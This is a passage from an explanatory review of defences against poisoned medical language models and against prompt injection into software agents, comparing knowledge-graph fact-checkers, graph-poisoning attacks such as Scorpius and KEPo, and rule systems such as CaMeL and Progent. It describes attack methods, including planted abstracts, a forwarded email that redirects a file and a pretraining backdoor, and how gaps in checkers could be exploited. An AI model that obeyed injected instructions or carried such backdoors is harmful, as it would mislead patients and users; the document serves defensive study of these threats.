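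Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on two general language tests and several sets of medical questions, including some from American medical licensing exams. Few of the questions would have concerned a poisoned topic. Models this small also tend to do little better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could not have lowered their scores much.

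Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm either. The team told a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract before each answer, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, these models had not learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents, so the first two remedies might work better in a finished chatbot.

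The models had received no general post-training, so the attack may also work differently on a finished chatbot. As in the 250-document experiment, the team put the poisoned text directly into the training data instead of publishing it online.

### One statement, step by step

The graph-based defence checks a model's answers rather than its weights, so a hospital could use it with a model it can't inspect. Suppose a poisoned model outputs, "Amoxicillin cures influenza within two days." This is false, because amoxicillin is an antibiotic and a virus causes influenza. The check has five steps.

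1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 turns each medical statement in the answer into a subject, a relation and an object. Here the result is (amoxicillin, cures, influenza).
2. **Matching.** A small language model called MedCPT converts each part into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning. The program uses these to find the closest terms in the graph. "Cures" becomes "may treat". The candidates for "influenza" might include both influenza and *Haemophilus influenzae* infection, a bacterial disease.
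3. **Exact matches.** If one candidate matches exactly, the program discards the others, so it keeps influenza. Amoxicillin can treat some *Haemophilus influenzae* infections, so the wrong choice here could have made the false statement look true.
4. **Negation.** The program looks for words such as "not" in the relation and finds none.
5. **Lookup.** The program searches the graph for (amoxicillin, may treat, influenza), doesn't find it, and flags the answer.

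If the model had written that amoxicillin does not treat influenza, the first three steps would have led to the same link, because the graph contains almost no negative statements. The link would still have been missing from the graph, but the program would have reversed its verdict because of the "not" and passed the true statement.

This reversal creates a weakness. If the graph has no link between a drug and one of its real side effects, a false assurance that the drug doesn't cause that side effect would also pass. An attacker with a copy of the graph could look for such gaps and write misinformation to fit them.

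The three-part form also loses detail. The first step drops "within two days", and it could drop a dose in the same way. An answer that recommended the right drug at ten times the safe dose might therefore pass, because the graph records only that the drug treats the disease.

### Ninety-two harmful answers and 5,590 harmless ones

In tests on whole passages, the defence had a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 80.3% and an F1 score of 85.7%. A review by Artsi and colleagues gives the precision as 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 86.3%. The supplement lists 81.3% as the recall for individual statements, so the review probably copied the wrong figure.

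These results look good partly because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes it possible to work out the false-positive rate. For every 100 harmful passages, the program flagged 91.9. With a precision of 80.3%, it must also have flagged

91.9 × (1/0.803 − 1) ≈ 22.5

harmless ones. An accuracy of 78.1% then implies about 40 harmless passages for every 100 harmful ones. The program therefore flagged 22.5 out of 40 harmless passages, or about 56%. A program that flagged every passage would have had a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 score of 83%, only slightly below the reported 85.7%.

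In normal use, harmful answers should be much rarer. If one answer in a hundred were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 answers would give these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,590 | 4,310 | 9,900 |
| Total | 5,682 | 4,318 | 10,000 |

Precision would fall to 1.6%, so a clinician who reviewed every flagged answer would read about 60 harmless ones for each harmful one. The check would be more useful for identifying answers to trust, because about one in 540 of the answers that pass would be harmful, compared with one in 100 overall. However, the hospital would have to withhold or review more than half of all answers.

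Results in the supplement suggest that automatic extraction causes many of the false alarms. When the team took statements directly from the graph and shuffled some to make them false, the program judged 99.4% correctly, so the lookup itself rarely fails. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22% when people, rather than GPT-4, extracted the statements. The comparison is rough because the share of harmful passages in that test was different. Even at 22%, precision would be only about 4% if one answer in a hundred were harmful.

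Many of the remaining false alarms probably come from true facts that the graph lacks. The team's main graph, BIOS, had 416,302 links between 21,706 concepts after the team removed synonyms. They also tried the US National Institutes of Health's Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies but contained only about 11% of the true relations in the test. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, for example, although removing the appendix is a standard treatment. With UMLS, the program flagged about 92% of harmless passages, by the same calculation as before.

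### Indirect links and unknown terms

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, also used UMLS but got more encouraging results. Their program, FAITH, finds the shortest path in the graph between a claim's subject and object and scores how well that path supports the claim, so the graph doesn't need to contain the exact statement.

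The first part of the score, S, measures how similar the relations along the path are in meaning to the claimed relation. A path that says a drug treats a disease supports a claim of treatment much better than one that says patients with the disease must avoid the drug. The full score for a claim is

W = S / [Σ e^(100 × PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁) + 1 / u(r_last)].

The sum covers the concepts eᵢ between the two ends of the path. PR is PageRank, a measure of how central a concept is in the graph, and u measures how closely each relation on the path is associated with the claimed one. Long paths and paths through very general concepts lower the score.

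For example, the claim that a dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis, a lung disease, might have an S of 0.8, with every u equal to 1. If the two concepts are linked directly, the sum is empty and the score is 0.8. If the path runs through one specific concept with a PageRank of 0.0001, the score is 0.8 / (1.01 + 1), or about 0.40. If it instead runs through a very general concept with a PageRank of 0.02, the score falls to 0.8 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.10.

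FAITH scores an answer by averaging the scores of its claims. In a test of the method, 20 British clinicians graded answers to 16 medical questions, some from official sources and others from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' grades, which means they account for about half of the variation in the grades. This was the highest correlation of any method tested; a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer had a correlation of only 0.081. The estimate for FAITH is fairly uncertain because each clinician graded only five answers.

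When clinicians picked out the most incorrect claim in an answer, it was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases. The scores could help a reviewer decide what to check first. But the errors were ordinary mistakes by unpoisoned models, so the study doesn't show how FAITH would perform against an attacker.

FAITH also handles gaps in the graph differently. If it can't match a drug or disease to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This avoids penalising an answer for mentioning something new, but a poisoned model could also recommend an invented drug without lowering its score. Alber and colleagues' program would probably flag the same claim, along with many true ones.

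Averaging can also hide a dangerous claim. If nine claims score 0.5 and one dangerous claim scores −0.5, the average is still 0.4. A hospital that wanted to catch poisoned answers would do better to look at the lowest score.

A third approach separates claims that conflict with the evidence from claims the evidence doesn't address. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) does this with medical documents as well as a graph. It breaks an answer into claims such as (ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding), then predicts whether the documents support each claim, contradict it or do neither. An operator could block contradicted claims and show the unaddressed ones to a clinician, which would probably cause less disruption than blocking both.

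### One planted paper among 3.8 million

All these checks assume that the graph is sound, but an attacker may be able to corrupt it. Yang, Xu and colleagues attacked a graph of links between drugs, diseases and genes in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024). Software had built the graph from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers. Researchers use such graphs to look for new uses for existing drugs.

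The attacker aims to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease. The team's program, Scorpius, first picks a false link that would raise the drug's ranking without looking suspicious. The link may connect the drug to something related, such as a gene, instead of directly to the disease. ChatGPT then writes an abstract that contains the link, and a second language model, BioBART, rewrites it. The software that builds the graph reads this abstract along with millions of real ones.

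A single planted abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Human reviewers found it hard to tell planted abstracts from real ones, and a detector based on GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the planted abstracts at its strict setting. The team's own detector, which looks for suspicious links, did better at a very strict setting but then also removed many real links.

Unlike these rankings, a fact-checker like the one Alber and colleagues built does a yes-or-no lookup, so the attacker only needs the software to extract one false link. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the drug and disease names in real abstracts. At least 30% of these abstracts created the false link, and at least 20% still did after the team replaced 60% of the words.

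One false abstract can be enough partly because the software uses a majority vote when papers disagree about how a drug relates to a disease. A false abstract about aspirin and heart attacks would compete with thousands of real ones, but one about a drug and a disease that nobody has studied together would have no competition. This probably also helps explain why new and rare drugs were more vulnerable. Larger and more varied graphs were more resistant, and a graph built from preprints, which authors post before peer review, was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

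BIOS, the graph that worked better for Alber and colleagues, was also compiled by software from PubMed. They didn't test an attack on it. The Pile includes PubMed too, so an attacker who got a false paper into PubMed might poison both the model and the graph that checks it. Both would then contain the same false statement, and the graph would no longer be an independent check.

### Changing a few words

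More recent attacks target graphs that a language model builds from a collection of documents. In graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, a chatbot looks up relevant parts of such a graph before it answers. Here the graph supplies the answer instead of checking it, but a fact-checker using the same kind of graph would inherit the same errors.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, assumed that the attacker could edit existing text but not add documents. In one attack, they found the parts of the graph with the most influence on a question and rewrote the corresponding passages. This produced the attacker's chosen answer in 93.1% of cases and changed as few as 48 of the 94,496 words.

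Their second attack degraded the graph as a whole. They replaced pronouns and names with vaguer expressions, so that the software no longer recognised when two passages were about the same thing. Changing 60 words out of 134,072 reduced the chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 50%. Such an attack would probably make a fact-checker raise more false alarms, because true links would be missing from the graph, whereas the first attack could make it approve a false statement.

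The attack in *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that knowledge changes. A program starts with a true fact and generates a plausible history that ends with the attacker's false claim as the latest finding. A chatbot that reads both may treat the false claim as a replacement for the true one. The table shows how often this attack and an older one, PoisonedRAG, produced the attacker's answer to medical questions. Local search looks for individual concepts and links, while global search looks for groups of related concepts.

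| Attack | Ordinary text retrieval | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, designed for ordinary retrieval | 72.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| KEPo, designed for graphs | 71.2% | 63.2% | 43.3% |

Building a graph stopped most of the older attacks, because the planted text had few connections to the rest of the graph. It was much less effective against attackers who had planned for it. Three standard defences, including one that scans for suspicious instructions, lowered the KEPo attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point in global search.

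*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) concludes from this research that the graph is a second attack surface rather than a second line of defence. That is a little too strong, since KEPo was still less successful with a graph than without one. The thesis also notes that researchers have tested each graph attack in a different setting, so the success rates can't be ranked.

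### Curated graphs and new findings

These attacks work because software adds whatever it reads to the graph. In a curated graph, people decide which sources and facts to include, so an attacker would have to deceive an editor, corrupt a source the editors trust or break into the database. The attacks above did none of these things. UMLS is closer to a curated graph than BIOS is, because it combines established medical vocabularies rather than claims from individual papers.

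A curated graph can also catch changes that can't be detected from the text alone. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that looks for suspicious wording and for contradictions within and between documents. It caught every document with a planted instruction, but none of the about 15 documents in which the attacker had only swapped names or numbers. A detector needs some outside knowledge of the drugs to notice that one drug's name has replaced another's.

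But curation takes time, and the results with UMLS show that even a trustworthy graph can have many gaps. When regulators approve a new drug, the graph can't support true statements about it until someone updates the graph. In the meantime, Alber and colleagues' program would flag such a statement, and FAITH would leave it out if the drug's name was missing. FAITH performed worse when Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the graph's concepts, and also when they added 20% more links that were false. An operator who updates the graph quickly to avoid gaps therefore risks adding more errors.

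Old facts cause the opposite problem. If doctors stop using a drug for a disease because a trial shows that it does harm, the link between the drug and the disease may stay in the graph for years. A simple link has no date, so the checker would approve outdated advice to use the drug and might flag an answer that correctly warned against it.

An experiment with an invented disease shows how hard it can be to decide which new findings to add. According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania in 2024 and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. The acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy. Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was suggesting it to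 people who described their symptoms.

A curated graph would have had no entry for bixonimania, so a strict lookup should have flagged these answers. A graph built automatically from preprints might have included it. Restricting the graph to peer-reviewed papers might not have kept it out, because one such paper cited a fake study and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* asked about it. If the graph recorded the source of every link, its operator could at least remove links that came from a retracted paper. The operator could also require support from several independent research groups before treating a new link as established.

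## Software agents restricted by written rules

Much of the trouble with the medical fact-checker came from turning free text into statements that a program could look up. A software agent's actions don't need this step, because the agent acts through tools, such as an email program or a payment service. It calls a tool by producing a named operation with arguments, for example send_email(to, subject, body), so a rule can compare the recipient's address with a list without interpreting any prose. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent can affect the outside world only through such calls, so a program that checks every call covers everything the agent does.

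The main threat to these agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. These instructions can resemble ordinary sentences, so they are hard to filter out, as poisoned web pages are. Shi and colleagues tested three filters for such instructions, all of which missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models instead of trying to recognise malicious text. One model plans the work without ever reading outside material. A second model, which has no tools, reads that material.

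Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Find Maria's latest email and send her the file she asks for." Maria wants the March budget, but her email includes a forwarded note saying that the file should go to an address outside the company. An ordinary agent reads the request and the note in one conversation and may obey the note. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works, which in this example would mean four steps:

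1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches Maria's latest email, gets the file's name from it, finds the file and sends it to Maria's address in the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, it passes the text to the reading model, which returns "March budget".
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. Maria's address comes from the contacts, while the file name comes from an email. Anything the program derives from the email keeps that label.
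4. Before calling send_email, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule for that tool. The rule might say that a private file can go only to people who have permission to read it.

The outside address has no effect, because the planning model finished the plan before the interpreter opened the email. The rule matters if the note changes the data instead. For example, if the reading model returned "staff salaries", the interpreter would find that file, but the rule would stop the interpreter from sending it to Maria.

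If the user says, "Send the budget to the address in Maria's email," the recipient has to come from outside material, so a strict rule would block the call even when the address is correct. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm.

The main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent can carry out only operations in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may determine which branch of the plan runs, for example whether to send a reminder about an unpaid invoice, but it can't add a new operation, however persuasive it is. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, and it doesn't ensure that the reading model's answers are correct. It also doesn't automatically carry over to a system of several agents, even if each one runs CaMeL.

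### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, without a defence, GPT-4.1 completed 75.3% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 88.7%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% from the original evaluation. The settings differed, so these figures don't give a single estimate of how much the defence reduces task completion.

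Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with the rules switched off and then on, to separate the effect of the plan from that of the rules. The last column counts only attacks in runs that finished.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, plan only | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, plan and rules | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
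| MiMo-v2.5, plan only | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, plan and rules | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The plan alone stopped all but five of 622 attacks. The rules stopped every attack, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points, because only 16 different tasks were used, each run three times. The attacks also tested the rules unevenly, because in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an operation that a plan for the user's task would not contain.

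TypeGuard, a system cited by Garby and colleagues, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them. Its designers concluded that many of the tasks need outside data to flow in ways that no secure policy would allow.

Planning in advance also makes agents complete fewer tasks, even without rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning, but better planning can't recover tasks that the rules forbid.

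Stronger models also resist more of the benchmark's attacks without help. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. CaMeL lowered the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. CaMeL's guarantee is most useful against such attackers because it doesn't depend on the wording of the attack.

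### AgentSpec and Progent

Rule languages leave the agent as it is and check each call before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this example for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent must ask the user before it pays anyone outside the family. Someone must also write the short program that decides who counts as family. In Progent, a rule for the email assistant might be `allow send_email when to == "maria@firm.example"`.

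The AgentSpec language lets a call proceed if no rule applies to it, so a harmful action that nobody foresaw gets through. Progent blocks such a call, as the 1990s specification for fingerd would have done, so it may also block a legitimate action that nobody foresaw.

| | AgentSpec | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A person or a language model | A language model for each task, within fixed rules set by people |
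| Calls that no rule covers | Allowed | Blocked |
| Harm prevented in the designers' tests | All hazardous household tasks; 333 of 422 risky programs flagged | Attack success on AgentDojo cut from 39.9% to 1.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 54.3% of household tasks, down from 58.6% | About as many as before |
| Delay | Less than 3 milliseconds to check a rule | Extra calls to a language model |

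Wang and colleagues say that AgentSpec caught more than 90% of risky programs, but it flagged 333 of 422, which is 79%. The higher figure apparently leaves out 58 programs in two categories where the agent hadn't produced the relevant flaw. People who inspected the 333 flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. The researchers wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably catch less in unfamiliar situations.

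Enforcing the rules adds negligible delay for agents that take 10 to 25 seconds over a task, unless a rule makes the agent wait for a person. Progent is slower because a language model writes and revises its rules, but *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that Progent added less delay than two other defences.

In *SecureClaw*'s rerun of AgentDojo, an agent restricted by Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as with CaMeL. Progent also let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks (3.2%), more than its designers found. It therefore seems to preserve more of an agent's usefulness than CaMeL does, but to allow a small number of successful attacks.

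### Rules written by language models

Writing rules by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a language model write the first set from the user's request alone. In its designers' tests, these initial rules reduced the success rate of attacks to 2.5%. The model then revises the rules as the agent gathers more information, which is risky because that information may include text written by an attacker.

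Progent controls this risk with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions is contained in another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the revised rules would allow, Progent applies the revision automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Restricting Slack messages to one colleague passes this test, but adding permission to send email fails it and so needs approval. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval. The 1.0% result assumes a careless user who approves everything. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every extension. Tallam and Miller note that people who see many warnings tend to approve them unread, so real users may be closer to the careless one.

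The solver can't check whether the rules themselves are sensible. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules, which stopped 87% of risky programs in new tests. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that should have protected important system files but covered only those named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on pouring liquids that also stopped a robot from watering a houseplant. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented five of eight traffic violations, while rules written by people prevented all eight. One of o1's rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

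Companies with written policies can give the language model a more precise starting point. *NOMOS* (2026) turns policy sentences into rules and stores the original sentence with each rule. In its airline example, a rule stops the agent from changing flights on a basic economy ticket. The agent receives the relevant policy sentence with the refusal and can try something else. An employee can also compare the rule with the policy without reading much code.

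*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with five models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents made none. When guarded agents received an explanation and a hint after each refusal, their task completion did not differ significantly from that of unguarded agents. This feedback raised completion for four of the five models compared with a bare refusal.

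Some policies concern a sequence of actions, such as looking up a payment before refunding it. *Sapien* (2026) can express such policies, but it uses a language model to check some conditions, so those checks are only as reliable as the model's judgement. Runtime controls for agents are also available as products, including NVIDIA's OpenShell. The results above come from benchmarks, where the tasks are known in advance and the rules don't need years of maintenance.

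### A ban on running downloaded code

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent through its pretraining data. A rule against running downloaded code would block this backdoor whatever its trigger was. That is a major advantage over searching for the trigger, which could be an ordinary file path.

CaMeL's separation of planning from reading offers less certain protection. The planning model would never read a trigger hidden on a web page, but it has to read the user's requests, which contained the triggers in the tests with ordinary file paths. A poisoned planning model could therefore include the download in the plan, and only a rule on the download call could then stop it.

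A person should write that rule, because a poisoned model that wrote its own rules might permit the download. Progent gives an organisation's fixed rules priority over those the language model writes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) shows how to test such rules without planting a backdoor. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test program inserts the harmful call itself, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The result therefore depends on the rules and not on the model's ability to resist the attack.

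However, programmers often need to run downloaded code. Installing a software package usually involves it, and some official installation instructions use the same kind of command as the backdoor. An operator could allow downloads from approved sources and require a person's approval for the rest. Suppose a company's agents install 500 packages a day and 95% come from approved sources. Staff would review 25 requests a day. If the backdoor activated once in a 30-day month, they would have to spot one harmful request among about 750 harmless ones.

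Such a ban is also hard to state exactly for an agent that works through a command line. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from a confidential one. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can track copies precisely. With a general command-line tool, each action is a single string of text, so the rule can only approximate what it is meant to prohibit. Narrower tools make the rules more reliable but limit what agents can do. Operators can also restrict which servers the agent's computer may contact, without having to interpret its commands.

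### Harm through permitted actions

Rules on tool calls can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task requires. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel, a dishonest description may persuade it to choose the attacker's hotel, and the rules permit the booking. They also exclude attacks that affect only the text the agent writes, for example by making a summary misleading.

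Tracking the origin of data has a similar limit. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which can do more tasks because it can decide, before reading a file, that the file's contents may be used for a payment. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request.

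The label correctly recorded that the payment details came from the file, but it couldn't show whether the bill was genuine. Removing Randori's power to approve such data blocked the attack, but also made it impossible to pay genuine bills from files. To tell genuine bills from false ones, a company would need other knowledge, such as a list of its suppliers' account numbers, though that list wouldn't catch a false bill from a real supplier.

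### Tasks without a complete list of actions

An agent can't always tell from a user's request which actions it will need to take. If the user says, "Do what Alice's email asks," the agent can't know whether to send a message, book a room or edit a spreadsheet until it has read the email. CaMeL has to finish its plan before reading it. Progent can start with permission to search the user's email and add more permissions later, but each addition needs approval, and the email that prompts the request might contain an attack.

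Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to restrict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for them by having the planning model write a plan in advance that covers many possible screens, such as one with a cookie notice. The average plan contained about 41 calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

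The researchers did not apply rules to individual actions. A function call to send an email includes the recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click might open a document or delete it.
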